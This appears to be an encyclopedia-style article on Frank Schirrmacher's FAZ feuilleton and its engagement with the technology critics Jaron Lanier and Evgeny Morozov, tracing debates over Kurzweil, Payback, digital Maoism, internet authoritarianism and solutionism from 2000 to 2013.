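# Frank Schirrmacher, Jaron Lanier and Evgeny Morozov: technology criticism in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung

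## Schirrmacher opens the arts pages to technologists, 2000–2008

Frank Schirrmacher (1959–2014) was a German journalist and author who was one of the heads of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a national daily with a conservative reputation, for the last twenty years of his life. He ran its feuilleton, the section for arts, ideas and cultural debate, and gave unusual space there to people who knew computers well and distrusted what companies and governments did with them. Among them were Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist and musician who did early work on virtual reality, and Evgeny Morozov, a Belarus-born writer on technology and politics. When Schirrmacher first turned the section towards technology, in the spring of 2000, he complained that European intellectuals took too little interest in it, and only later became a critic of the same kind as Lanier and Morozov.

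### The section and its editor

Much of a feuilleton covers books, theatre and concerts, but German historians and philosophers also use it to argue about politics. In June 1986 the FAZ printed a speech by the historian Ernst Nolte that set off the Historikerstreit, a long public quarrel over whether the Nazi genocide was historically unique. Schirrmacher was then a junior editor and a protégé of the historian Joachim Fest, whom he later succeeded as co-publisher.

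In Schirrmacher's day, five *Herausgeber* ran the FAZ together, and a foundation stood behind the company. The paper still has no single editor-in-chief. Edge's *Frank Schirrmacher 1959-2014* (2014), a memorial page by the American literary agent John Brockman, describes the post of *Herausgeber* as a mix of section head, co-editor-in-chief and chief executive, whereas the usual English translation, "publisher", suggests an owner or a businessman. In that post, Schirrmacher could get a new enthusiasm into print quickly and at length.

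Schirrmacher rose quickly. According to *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (2014), Albrecht von Lucke's essay in Blätter on how the German intellectual had changed, he was an intern at 24, joined the feuilleton in 1985 and succeeded the celebrated critic Marcel Reich-Ranicki as literary editor in 1989, when he was not quite thirty. In 1994 he followed Fest as co-publisher. He had studied literature and philosophy and written his doctorate on Kafka, which did not obviously prepare him for genetics or software.

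Von Lucke sees a change of method in the promotion. Professors had started the great debates of the old Federal Republic and conducted them in the newspapers, whereas Schirrmacher wanted the newspaper itself to start them. Eleven editors left in two waves, in dispute with him over the section's direction.

### The manifesto of May 2000

Schirrmacher met Brockman early in 2000 through Hubert Burda, a German media magnate. By Brockman's account, the manifesto came out of several long telephone calls that followed. Brockman sold science books for a living and ran Edge, a website where scientists and technologists published essays and argued over them. He called such people the third culture.

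The phrase goes back to the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow, who in 1959 described the sciences and the humanities as two camps that had failed to communicate. Snow hoped for a third culture in which people with a humanist education would explain the work of physicists and biologists. In Brockman's version, the scientists addressed the public themselves, on questions once left to humanists. Brockman had a commercial interest in the idea Schirrmacher was importing, because he was a literary agent and some of the scientists were his clients. Edge's *The Victory of the Third Culture* (2000), an English translation of a German press article from that July, reported that he represented more than 150 scientists and that his firm had just sold one astrophysicist's book for two million dollars.

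Schirrmacher had already turned to genetics before Brockman's programme began. On 18 April 2000, five weeks before the manifesto, the FAZ published his *Die Patente der Fliege* (2000), an account of meeting Craig Venter, the American biochemist whose company Celera Genomics was decoding the human genome. It appeared beside a long interview with Venter about gene patents, Schirrmacher and Müller-Jung's *Dies ist ein Handelskrieg* (2000) ("This is a trade war").

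The manifesto appeared on 23 May as "Die Nachschulung. Europa schläft" ("The Retraining: Europe Is Asleep"), and Edge published an English version in July, *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech* (2000). Schirrmacher opened with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who predicted that computers would exceed human brain power within his readers' lifetimes. Hardly anyone in Germany knew Kurzweil's name, and Schirrmacher blamed the intellectuals for that. He pictured one of them fumbling with a new word-processing package and recoiling from the cables. Such people had experienced the new age as a retraining course, first from typewriter to computer and then from computer to internet, so they treated it like the car and the refrigerator, as one more thing to get used to. Schirrmacher accepted that Kurzweil might well be wrong that twenty years of biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing would change life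 more than the whole twentieth century had. But he thought the claim was worth debating, and warned that while Europeans avoided the debate, people elsewhere were programming their future.

The rest of the essay is mostly star-struck reportage from America. Nathan Myhrvold, who had made a fortune as Microsoft's research strategist, gives a thirty-year-old AI entrepreneur fifteen minutes in the lobby of the Waldorf-Astoria, which reminds Schirrmacher of Goethe asking the young Heine what he was working on. Schirrmacher also repeats Myhrvold's arithmetic without checking it. Computers had become a million times faster since 1970, and at the same pace, he wrote, a machine in 2010 would need thirty seconds for a task that would take a 1970s computer a million years. A millionfold gain in thirty years implies another hundredfold gain by 2010, so the task would actually take about four days.

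Lanier appears among these Americans as one of the country's "cyber-gurus". He told Schirrmacher that Europe had stopped thinking but had supplied the software, because computers would soon be asking the old questions about being and consciousness and could then run Kant and Heidegger. He added that philosophers had used humankind to beta-test their programs. Schirrmacher ended with the same image, writing that Europe had to be more than a supplier of ego crises and melancholy and that "We should be helping write the code for tomorrow." Over the next few months the FAZ would run a series by third-culture authors to give its readers at least some warning.

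### A summer of science on the arts pages

The best-known text of the series was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Early in June the FAZ reprinted the essay in German from the American magazine *Wired*, and Schirrmacher introduced it on the front page. The sociologist Jost Halfmann summarizes Joy's argument in *Schlecht geträumt*. If computing speed doubles every two years, machines will match the human brain by about 2020. They will then be able to copy and improve themselves, and because robots can pass on memory and language directly, without the slow process of culture, they may eventually displace people altogether. Kurzweil accepted much the same forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that computer viruses had also strengthened the defences of networks, and that humanity would learn to manage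 self-copying nanorobots in the same way.

Other pieces came through Brockman. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, published his manifesto "The Second Coming" simultaneously in English on Edge and in German in the FAZ, and many such joint publications followed. Within weeks Schirrmacher had also introduced his readers to the ideas of Venter, the geneticist James Watson and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran.

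On 27 June 2000, Schirrmacher filled six pages of the feuilleton with the letters A, C, G and T, printed in columns and in groups of six, like words. The FAZ explained that Venter had sent the data at three o'clock the previous morning and that it contained the last sequence of the human genome that Celera had decoded. The headline was "Craig Venter's last words". The same day's paper included an article by the geneticist Hans Lehrach, *Wichtiger als die Mondlandung* (2000), or "More Important than the Moon Landing". Readers without a laboratory could learn nothing from the sequence itself, but printing it in the feuilleton was a clear claim that genetics now belonged in an arts section. When Schirrmacher died fourteen years later, his colleagues at the rival Süddeutsche Zeitung still called the pages unforgettable.

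### The charge of technophilia

In the left-wing weekly Jungle World that August, Manfred Hermes (2000), in *Avantgarde spielen* ("Playing Avant-Garde"), accused the FAZ of forcing a "technophile credo" on its readers every day. He complained that articles that belonged under science, business or motoring had moved onto the culture pages, and that interviews, until then almost unknown in the section, now took up much of its space. Schirrmacher had played Cassandra in his introduction to Joy, Hermes wrote, but was really fascinated, and the whole campaign looked partly like a private hobby.

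Besides mocking the programme, Hermes found it thin, with the same two names, Kurzweil and Joy, appearing week after week. He also found it provincial, because Schirrmacher wrote as if Germany had ignored a subject that its artists and curators had debated throughout the nineties, and he left out Donna Haraway, the American feminist theorist of the cyborg. Hermes questioned the purpose of a feuilleton whose editor believed that machines would soon set and solve every problem. Novels, films and criticism would then become a playground for a superfluous species, and cultural journalists would lose their critical distance from events and have the new task of passing on the fascination. He also suspected that the paper wanted attention, because the internet was multiplying the sources of news and even an elegant conservative daily had to compete to be noticed.

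Hermes was careless with facts. He dated the genome pages to July and wrote that Kurzweil worked for Sun, which was Joy's company. But he was right about the tone, as the Waldorf-Astoria scene shows, and that few people were involved. "Technophile" fits less well, because the text Schirrmacher put on his front page predicted the end of humanity, and his manifesto left open whether Kurzweil was right about anything.

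Halfmann's criticism of the book of the debate goes deeper. He argued that the optimists and the pessimists both make the mistake of comparing machines with human beings and leaving out society. Engineers produce far more inventions than anyone will ever use. Only those that find buyers and fit with the law, industrial standards and what people consider decent survive, so nobody can predict the future from a curve of processor speeds. Society was the main thing missing from the FAZ's coverage in the summer of 2000. Apart from the patents in the Venter interview, Schirrmacher's early pieces barely cover who would own the new machines or who might regulate them. He wrote about technology as something that would happen to Europe unless Europe quickly joined in.

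This record is hard to square with his later reputation as a critic of the digital economy, which rests mainly on *Payback*, his 2009 book on what computers do to human attention. A change of mind explains it better than the claim in the Süddeutsche obituary, part of which Edge republished, that a European schooling in critical thought left him largely immune to the euphoria from America. The manifesto shows little sign of such immunity. His views on economics also changed over the same years. In a 2002 interview that von Lucke cites in Blätter, Schirrmacher said he had always believed that if there was a way forward, it lay through the free play of forces. Within ten years he was wondering in public whether the left had been right after all. Throughout, he believed that computing and genetics belonged in the culture pages and that the people who built the machines should explain them there.

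In 2001 Kiepenheuer & Witsch published the debate as a paperback, *Die Darwin AG* ("Darwin Inc."), with Schirrmacher as editor. He then turned away from technology for a time, and his next campaign was about old age. *Das Methusalem-Komplott* (2004) predicted a war between the generations, and the FAZ kept the subject going for months. Von Lucke thinks the book's forecasts read like madness ten years on. He sees the book as typical of Schirrmacher, who in his view took up trends that others had started and made them much bigger.

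### Lanier and Morozov up to 2008

Schirrmacher had quoted Lanier in the manifesto as someone convinced that technical evolution was creating artificial intelligence. Four months later Lanier published "One Half of a Manifesto" on Edge, which attacked that belief. *Excerpts from “One Half of a Manifesto”* (2001) opens with his statement that for twenty years he had been "on the inside of a revolution, but on the outside of its resplendent dogma". He called this dogma cybernetic totalism, the view that minds, living things and the whole physical universe are fundamentally computers. Given those twenty years, Lanier is unlikely to have changed his mind over the summer, so Schirrmacher had probably mistaken a good deal of teasing about Kant's buggy software for sincere belief.

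Lanier was a technology insider. He entered college at fifteen and coined the term "virtual reality" before he was twenty-five, according to Damien Cave's profile *Artificial Stupidity*, and he led early efforts to build it. He later headed work on Internet2, an academic network, taught at several American universities and played music with Philip Glass and Ornette Coleman.

His best-known essay of the decade, *Digital Maoism*, appeared at the end of May 2006, again on Edge. Lanier (2006) began by complaining that Wikipedia kept describing him as a film director because of one bad short film, and that whenever anyone corrected the entry, somebody else changed it back within a day. He objected to the growing faith that a crowd is wise as a whole and that a text improves when its authors disappear, though not to Wikipedia as an experiment. Lanier argued that a text is more than a set of accurate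 statements, because readers need to sense who is speaking to understand it.

He thought the same faith lay behind the websites that ranked other people's links by algorithm, and the newer ones that ranked the rankings. On the day he was writing, one of these gave a student's ice-cream-eating record at least as much prominence as a serious earthquake in Java. He granted that crowds do some things better than individuals. If a class of students guesses the number of jellybeans in a jar, the average comes out very close. But an individual has to put the beans in the jar first, and where taste and judgement matter, the average answer can be badly wrong. He argued that people make themselves stupid so that an artificial intelligence program will look smart, and that they do the same for a crowd. He also wrote that "The aggregator is richer than the aggregated", because Google News had a more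 secure financial future than the reporters whose work it collected.

Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, answered that nobody important there held the belief Lanier attacked, and that individuals using their own judgement wrote the articles. Lanier then complained, in a note preserved in Edge's press digest (2006), that many of his critics seemed not to have read him, since he had exempted Wikipedia from the charge of collectivism. He had a point, but he caused some of the confusion himself by putting Mao in his title and opening with Wikipedia.

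The German translation of the essay, *Digitaler Maoismus* (2006), appeared on 15 June on the website of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, not in Schirrmacher's FAZ, with an introduction by its translator, Andrian Kreye. Six years after the FAZ had announced its third-culture series, its Munich competitor was publishing the same kind of writing, and on this occasion it had the better text.

Morozov was twenty-two that year and a believer in technology. He later told the story in an interview with New Left Review, in which he criticized his younger self. He grew up in Soligorsk, a Belarusian mining town where his whole family worked for the state potash company, and won a scholarship to the American University in Bulgaria. An internship at JP Morgan in Bournemouth, where he checked traders' entries for typing errors, ended his interest in investment banking. He also spent a year in Berlin studying Freud,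 Marx and Foucault, which seemed useless to him at the time. From about 2003 he wrote a column for *Akzia*, a free Russian paper found in cafés.

Two events in 2004 led Morozov to his subject, the political use of new media. Howard Dean relied on blogs and small online donations in his campaign for the Democratic nomination in the United States, and text messages and the blogging site LiveJournal seemed to have helped bring out protesters in Ukraine's Orange Revolution. With an election due in Belarus in 2006, Morozov went to work for Transitions Online, an NGO in Prague that trained journalists in the former Soviet bloc and was moving into blogs and social networks. Its money came from George Soros's foundations, the National Endowment for Democracy and other American organisations, and the Czech and Swedish governments. Morozov wrote about new media for it, took over its Belarus blog and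 then travelled the region giving training sessions.

The work was based on digital utopianism, the belief that networks and computers by their nature make people freer, wiser or more equal. The donors believed that dictators were too dim and too afraid of technology to control the internet. But in the field Morozov saw governments hire bloggers, steer online conversations, increase surveillance and knock hostile websites offline, and they learned faster than the NGOs had expected. He also thought the NGOs themselves did harm, because activists who might have built something on their own learned to live from grant to grant. By August 2008 he no longer wanted to do the work. He took an Open Society Fellowship, also funded by Soros, and chose to spend it in New York because he thought it would be easier to get a book published there.

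## Shared doubts about the internet, 2009–2012

Schirrmacher returned to the subject of computers in the summer of 2009. Brockman had not heard from him for a while when, in July, Schirrmacher emailed from Vietnam to ask for help with questions to the historian of science George Dyson, the computer designer Danny Hillis, the economist Richard Thaler and Larry Page of Google. Dozens more emails followed. In November Schirrmacher published *Payback*. Its theme, stated in the subtitle, is why the information age forces people to do what they do not want to do, and how they can win back control of their thinking.

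Shortly before the book came out, Brockman recorded a conversation with Schirrmacher in Frankfurt, which Edge published on 27 October 2009 as *The Age of the Informavore*. Schirrmacher spoke in English, his second language, and Brockman left the transcript almost unedited, so the argument is fragmented.

### Payback and the informavore

An informavore is an organism that consumes information. Schirrmacher credited the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, and connected it to Dennett's remark that there was a population explosion of ideas but not enough brains to cover them. Schirrmacher reasoned that ideas need human attention to survive, and that this attention is limited. Darwin had learned from Malthus that when a population outgrows its food, its members compete and many starve. Ideas would likewise compete for attention, many would get too little to survive, and people would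 depend on software to choose among them because no one could get through them all unaided.

Schirrmacher had noticed people forgetting things and relying on their gadgets instead of their memory. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had told him that thinking was moving from the brain to a platform outside the body. Schirrmacher took this to mean that judgements about what mattered in his life, which he had always made in his own head, would soon be made elsewhere, and that people would lose their rules of thumb, as they had begun to lose their arithmetic skills once they had calculators.

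Schirrmacher feared that people would adapt their thinking to computers. In the interview, he compared this to the late nineteenth century, when new machines required workers to adapt their muscles and experts began counting calories to get more out of the workers. Now the brain had to adapt, he argued, and multitasking was how people trained it. He called this digital Taylorism, after the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who timed and standardised factory work. Factory workers could at least blame the factory, but people who cannot keep up with several streams of information tend to blame themselves. This explains why he thought a private feeling of exhaustion was a political matter.

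He saw two more nineteenth-century ideas returning at a personal level: Darwinism in the competition for web traffic, and communism in the expectation that people would write for free. As a newspaper publisher, he had an obvious interest in the last complaint. In December, a reader commenting online as steppenhund (2009) defended him against the suspicion that he had written *Payback* to sell newspapers. The reader understood the book to say that people were changing, but not for the worse.

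Schirrmacher expected the hardest dispute to be about prediction. Apple's iTunes already predicted which music a customer would like, and he imagined Google predicting whether that evening's concert would be any good. Politicians in Berlin were discussing whether blogs could help them foresee terrorism. If software could predict people this well, he thought, the old argument about free will would no longer be theoretical. He relied on the psychologist John Bargh, whose experiments seemed to show that small cues, called primes, influence our behaviour without our noticing. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce some of the best-known priming results, so this part of his argument is weaker than it looked in 2009.

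Schirrmacher insisted that "we are not talking about cultural pessimism". His subject was a collision between a technology of thinking and the European history of thought, and he wanted Germans to know more about software. He complained of an old German arrogance towards technology and the lack of German thinkers like Hillis. He said Shakespeare and Kafka had translated society into literature, and he wanted newspapers to find people who could do the same for code, and to review software as they reviewed books. This proposal shows that he had not given up on the culture, but almost everything he described was happening to people, and he suggested little they could do about it.

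Schirrmacher's evidence was mostly anecdotal, as several people who replied on Edge noticed. David Gelernter, whom the FAZ had published in 2000, answered that people had relied on devices to remember things since clay tablets, and asked who was the first man to forget his wedding anniversary. Annalena McAfee, a former editor of the Guardian's literary supplement, wanted studies of memory loss among the young before she would believe that human behaviour had changed. Steven Pinker was kinder and thought Schirrmacher had avoided both moral panic and fatalism. Andrian Kreye, who had translated Lanier's "Digital Maoism" three years earlier, wrote in the Süddeutsche Zeitung that *Payback* brought the digital debate up to date but did not advance it.

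### What Lanier and Morozov replied on Edge

Lanier and Morozov both joined this discussion and wrote for Edge. Their replies are comments of a few paragraphs each on an interview, not FAZ articles.

Lanier wrote that Schirrmacher had correctly perceived the dominant form of digital modernity, and that it was urgent to find a softer and warmer one. But he rejected the idea that the network has powers of its own. He argued that people made the internet, that it holds only the information they put in, and that this information means nothing until an individual understands it. He added that if free will is an illusion, the internet is doubly an illusion.

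Lanier also thought the picture was politically dangerous. If the message of modern life is that computers exist and people don't, he argued, most people will reject modern life and the future will belong to religious fanatics. He thought only a technical elite liked the message, because its members expected to benefit, and that they were fooling themselves. Schirrmacher had spoken with interest of the Pirate Party, which grew out of internet culture and had just won two per cent in the German election. Lanier predicted that the Pirates would thrive briefly and then hand their tools to more fanatical groups. This was guesswork, and his remarks about a race between digital immortality and religious birth rates were even more speculative. His main objection was that the trend was worth resisting, and he asked Schirrmacher to "shed the tone of inevitability".

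Morozov, then twenty-five and a blogger for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, said he shared many of Schirrmacher's concerns but wanted to move the discussion from cognition to character and identity. He granted that the amount of free knowledge online was staggering, but he cared more about how people consumed it and how it changed the way they saw themselves. Teenagers had always built an identity out of songs, films and books, he said, but now their friends watched them do it, and every album came with a count of the other people who had bought it. He expected this to lead to more conformity, despite the enormous choice.

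Here he disagreed with Schirrmacher. He suggested that the tragedy of the informavore might lie less in the quantity of information than in young people consuming it for the sake of their reputation, which could make them "extremely placid and conforming creatures". He doubted that such citizens could sustain a democracy. He also worried about people who could never lose touch with their past. Former classmates used to find out who had the better job once a year at a reunion, if at all, but they now found out daily on Facebook.

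Morozov had no more data than Schirrmacher, and he too wrote as if the internet affected everybody in the same way. But he placed the problem in the relations between people rather than in the overloaded individual mind, as Schirrmacher did. Lanier had placed it in the beliefs of those who built the machines.

### Iran as the test case

Morozov's own subject was dictatorship. In June 2009 hundreds of thousands of Iranians protested against the official result of a presidential election, and Western journalists called the protests a Twitter revolution. In November Morozov published the essay *How dictators watch us on the web* (2009) in the British magazine *Prospect*. He argued that the web was a boon for bullies, and called Clay Shirky, a New York University teacher who wrote about how groups organise online, "the man most responsible for the intellectual confusion". In *The net advantage*,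 Shirky accepted part of the criticism and disputed the rest. Brockman then invited the two to meet.

He published their conversation on Edge in April 2010 as *Digital Power and Its Discontents*, and versions appeared in the FAZ and the Italian daily La Stampa. Shirky argued that regimes such as Iran's and Burma's feared citizens who could find one another and act together, and that they were right to. Iran had blocked Facebook days before the vote, when nobody knew what would follow, and Burma had shut down communications in a panic during the unrest of 2007. He thought access to other people mattered more than access to information. Little would change in China if the government stopped censoring foreign websites but kept its control over what citizens said to each other, whereas a great deal would change if citizens could coordinate better, even with that censorship in place. His example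 was the mothers of Sichuan, who had never organised before an earthquake in 2008 killed their children in badly built schools, and who then protested daily and put the record online.

Shirky also thought that repression had drawbacks for governments. Iran had announced that it would replace Google's email with a national service, and he doubted that it had the engineers to run one. He thought a government might sacrifice half a per cent of growth a year when oil was above a hundred dollars a barrel, but not when it was at seventy.

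Morozov answered that blocking Facebook proved only that Iran could block it. The authorities had blocked and unblocked the site several times that year, and Cambodia had switched off text messages around an election in 2007 although there was no sign of a rebellion organised by text message. He suspected that the Iranian blocks were incomplete because the police learned so much from watching opponents organise in public. He saw plenty of online coordination but little sign that it had brought people onto the streets who would otherwise have stayed at home. Nine months later the protests had faded, and many of the protesters were in prison, in exile or dead.

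Morozov also described subtler methods. When a young man died in police custody in the Chinese province of Yunnan, officials let people rage online and then chose fifteen volunteers to inspect the jail. The volunteers found nothing, and the anger passed. It later emerged that nearly all of them had worked for state media. By his figures, China had spent about 120 billion dollars on putting government services online by 2003, and some 70 million on its censorship project. He concluded that the internet might make the Communist Party more efficient and more legitimate without making it democratic.

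Shirky and Morozov both drew broad conclusions from a few cases, as Shirky admitted. Shirky took censorship as proof that the threat to governments was real, although a frightened government can misjudge what threatens it. Morozov explained blocking as a show of strength and incomplete blocking as surveillance, so hardly anything a regime did could count as evidence against him. He had the stronger argument on Iran, because the government had survived, but neither man could know whether the protesters would have done better or worse without Twitter.

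They agreed most on American policy. When asked what he would advise Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, Morozov said "Do no harm." Her officials were taking technology executives on foreign tours, which made Google and Twitter look like arms of the American government. Google was also cooperating with the National Security Agency at the time. He asked whether Google should become the next Halliburton, the military contractor known for its ties to Dick Cheney.

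In a reply to Morozov and Shirky on Edge, Lanier wrote that Facebook and Twitter had not improved American democracy, so it was odd to expect them to bring democracy to others. He argued that their makers had designed them primarily to gather "spy-agency-like data in a seductive way", and that mobs were a side effect. Morozov, by contrast, mainly described how police used social networks.

### The Net Delusion

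Morozov turned the argument into a book, *The Net Delusion*, in January 2011. According to the Columbia Journalism Review profile *Evgeny vs. the internet* (2014), he attacked what he called cyber-utopianism, the idea that technology is the key ingredient in promoting democracy. He traced how far this idea had spread in politics and public opinion. Ronald Reagan had promised in 1989 that the David of the microchip would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. In an interview with Robert Coalson of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Morozov said that Russia, China and Iran had quickly found ways to track activists, often modelled on monitoring tools Western companies used commercially.

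Morozov presented the book at an awkward time. At the Carnegie Council in New York on 25 January, his host began with the news from Tunisia, where protesters had driven out the president eleven days earlier. A successful uprising in which protesters used Facebook did refute the slogan one event had used to advertise the book, that the regimes in Tehran and Beijing were the web's greatest beneficiaries. But the Internet Governance Project's *What is Evgeny Morozov trying to prove?* (2011) had already complained that this slogan misrepresented the book. The reviewer found the book highly original but its message murky, perhaps contradictory.

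Morozov also came to have doubts about the internet. When he was a fellow at Georgetown University, foreign-policy experts asked him about the future of the internet in the Middle East but never about the Middle East itself. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he began to question whether new media had the same predictable effect in every country. That doubt also weakens his 2009 reply to Schirrmacher, and it led him towards his later attack on solutionism, which treats political problems as problems for technology to solve.

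### You Are Not a Gadget

Lanier's first book, *You Are Not a Gadget*, came out in January 2010, two months after *Payback*. It extends the case he had made against the wisdom of crowds in "Digital Maoism". In her New York Times review, which Edge republished as *A Rebel in Cyberspace, Fighting Collectivism* (2010), Michiko Kakutani recalled that essay's warning that a "hive mind" can easily turn into mob rule. In the book, Lanier also traced the state of the web to choices programmers had made decades earlier, which later software depended on so heavily that users mistook them for facts of nature. *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt, compares religious fundamentalists with believers in the Singularity, the moment when machines are supposed to overtake us. Kurzweil, whom Schirrmacher had discovered in 2000, was one of its leading proponents.

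A newer argument was economic: as technology improves, more people should be able to make a living with their brains, but online they were learning to give their work away. Lanier told Scientific American, for *The Wisdom of the Hive*, that the present direction led to "universal impoverishment". He still liked the internet, but he thought information on the web should not be free.

Lanier's account of the web's history was less convincing. He wrote that the web should have followed the model of ThinkQuest, a contest in which teams of students built educational sites, instead of the wiki, and that only "hive ideology" had prevented this. Joseph Reagle, in his critical review *Lanier's Not a Gadget*, found the conceit of that sentence mind-boggling. Wikis may have won simply because they were easy to use, a possibility that Lanier's sentence excludes. Reagle also defended the film parodies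 and mash-ups that Lanier disliked, arguing that they take nothing away from the original.

Lanier's book and Schirrmacher's *Payback* share the fear that people shrink themselves to fit their machines. Schirrmacher described the network as an environment that selects ideas and retrains brains, so he looked to individuals to regain control of their thinking. Lanier blamed design decisions and a bad philosophy, which engineers could revise. Lanier's account is more useful because it identifies people who could have acted differently, though Schirrmacher saw more clearly how it feels to live with the result. The German edition of Lanier's book had a subtitle meaning roughly that the future still needs us, which Edge's *Peace Prize for Jaron Lanier* gives in English. The subtitle reverses the title of Bill Joy's essay, which Schirrmacher had introduced on his front page ten years before.

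### What the FAZ printed

Little is documented of what the FAZ published by Lanier or Morozov before 2013. The only certain text is the German version of Morozov's conversation with Shirky, *Das Unbehagen an der digitalen Macht* ("The Discontent with Digital Power"), which appeared on the paper's website on 10 April 2010. According to press notices collected by Edge, it also ran in the Sunday edition, which one notice dates to 11 April. Edge's listing puts Schirrmacher's name at the top, but the text is a shortened translation of the dialogue between Morozov and Shirky, not an essay written for the FAZ. The cuts included a passage in which Morozov said that young Belarusians in 2006 had thought they could "blog the dictatorship away".

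The FAZ probably published more by Morozov. Brockman wrote in his introduction to Morozov and Shirky that the paper had featured Morozov's writing in the preceding weeks, but he gave no title. On 8 January 2010, Schirrmacher introduced a selection from 121 answers to Edge's annual question, how the internet was changing the way people think. He praised Edge for its depth and complained that Germans still discussed the information age as a squabble over media interests. It is unclear whether he chose an answer by Lanier or Morozov. No FAZ text by Lanier from these years is confirmed, though the paper may have printed some. Lanier's documented exchanges with Schirrmacher in this period took place on Edge.

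## Surveillance, data markets and Google, 2013 to June 2014

In *Payback*, Schirrmacher had worried about what computers do to attention. His last book, *Ego*, appeared in German in 2013 and in English in 2015. In it he turned from psychology to economics and wrote about a theory of human behaviour that he believed economists had built into computers. The financial crisis had prompted him to write the book, though he called the crisis only a symptom.

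### Ego

Schirrmacher starts with American radar crews in the first years of the Cold War, who kept nodding off in their bunkers while watching their screens for Soviet bombers. Scientists from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the military, recorded the men's faces every thirty seconds and looked for a way to keep them alert. In Schirrmacher's account, they taught the men to treat the screen as an opponent at poker. A dot could be an airliner or a bomber, and the only safe assumption was that the other player cared about nothing but winning and might be bluffing.

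Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police offer each of two prisoners, who cannot talk to each other, a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Schirrmacher argued that this way of thinking outlived the Cold War. Hedge funds adopted it and now use computers to guess rivals' intentions from huge amounts of data. From finance it spread to the software through which people work, shop and keep up friendships. He argued that systems that assume everybody is selfish teach people to act selfishly, which eventually makes the assumption true. He called the result information capitalism.

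The history is the weak part of Schirrmacher's argument. He links the radar room to the trading floor largely by resemblance, citing an anthropologist who spent two years as a trader and saw the same bluffs and surprise attacks there fifty years later. He also treats "rational" as if it meant "selfish", although a player in game theory may want anything, including another player's happiness. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine itself, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein called game theory no more than a collection of concepts and models, and regretted that he could not use it to bring the world relief. Schirrmacher could have replied that a weak theory still does damage if banks and internet companies program their computers with it. That claim is the better half of the book, and it holds even if game theory is false, as long as the theory is popular.

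*Ego* also shows how far Schirrmacher's politics had moved. In 2002 he had trusted the free play of forces, but now he was attacking a "dominant school of Anglo-Saxon economists". *Wo endet das Leben eines Konservativen*, an essay on his death, still describes the book as a defence of the free and irreplaceable human mind, and calls that creed deeply conservative. The essay came from the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, a foundation close to Bavaria's Christian Social Union.

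### Solutionism

Morozov's second book, *To Save Everything, Click Here*, came out in March 2013. It criticizes solutionism, his term for recasting social and political problems as things for technology to fix. A Boston Review profile, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *a cyber-pessimism that could at times be just as dogmatic*, divides his case into two objections. The first is that solutionists turn public problems into private ones, for example by offering an app that nudges each person to eat better instead of regulating what goes into food. The second is that some of the vices they want to cure are worth keeping. Morozov thought that people benefit from some ignorance, ambivalence and even hypocrisy, which a perfectly efficient life would have no room for. According to the Carnegie Council's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the theme when he presented the book in New York that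 April was what happens to a society that treats its moral dilemmas as easily manageable matters of efficiency.

Farhad Manjoo, Slate's technology columnist, made the most detailed objection in an exchange of letters with Morozov in 2013. Manjoo covered Silicon Valley as a reporter and did not recognise it in the book. Morozov had described a place where everyone tracks their own sleep and steps, prefers algorithms to people and eagerly follows what the media pundit Jeff Jarvis says. Manjoo said that Jarvis was a consultant in New York whom nobody in the industry took seriously, and that Apple, the Valley's most profitable company, just wanted to sell people things and had no wish to fix politics or crime.

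Morozov replied that he had never meant to accuse all of Silicon Valley. He conceded that Apple did not fit and said that he attacked everyone equally. He defended his attention to prototypes, arguing that it was better to criticise bad ideas early. Manjoo then quoted the book's first sentence, which begins "Silicon Valley is guilty of many sins", and counted how often the book named particular people. Clay Shirky, the New York professor with whom Morozov had argued about Iran, appeared almost sixty times, Steve Jobs and Manjoo himself seven times each, and Larry Page of Google three times. Manjoo argued that Morozov, who scolded others for talking about "the Internet" as though it had a single will, was doing the same with "Silicon Valley". He also doubted that a few approving remarks by city employees in Edmonton and Boston meant that dystopia was coming.

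Manjoo had the better argument about the book's evidence. The name count is crude, but it suggests that Morozov spent more effort on people who talk about technology than on people who make it. Columbia Journalism Review described irritating the influential as his primary occupation, and pundits react more readily than chief executives. But Manjoo granted that much of the critique fitted Google, the company Morozov mostly had in mind when he wrote for Schirrmacher. Firms can also collect data about their customers without a mission to save the world, as Amazon does, though Manjoo offered it as a company that merely sells a lot of stuff at low prices. The objection therefore weakens the thesis about solutionism but largely doesn't apply to what Morozov went on to write in the FAZ.

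The blogger Marcel Weiß took Manjoo's side at once. In *Morozov und das schiefe Bild des Silicon Valley* ("Morozov and the Skewed Picture of Silicon Valley"), Weiß (2013) thought it easier to treat the industry as a sect and pounce on whoever said the most absurd thing. He joked that Manjoo's only mistake was that Frank Schirrmacher would never invite him to dinner.

### Two essays for the FAZ

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting, partly through American internet companies. Morozov, who had warned about surveillance for years, suddenly had a large audience. He wrote a column for the FAZ, "Silicon Demokratie", and long essays that the paper also published in English on its website.

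The first of them, "Information Consumerism: The Price of Hypocrisy", appeared in July. Matthias Kirschner of the Free Software Foundation Europe recommended it to his colleagues and listed its main points. In *My name is America and I'm a dataholic*, Kirschner (2013) wrote that Morozov argued that a country cannot strengthen its sovereignty while it relies on foreign networks, and that nobody can build insecure communications and expect only Western governments to exploit them. Morozov also argued that encrypting email would not be enough, because household appliances were going online too. He added that even if the law stopped the NSA from tapping cables, the agency might one day buy the data on the open market.

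The title of Morozov's *Information Consumerism* refers to treating personal data as a private good to trade, without regard to the effects on others. Morozov uses car insurance to illustrate those effects. A driver installs a sensor, proves to her insurer that she drives more safely than average, and gets a discount. But an insurer that charges safer drivers less has to charge the rest more.

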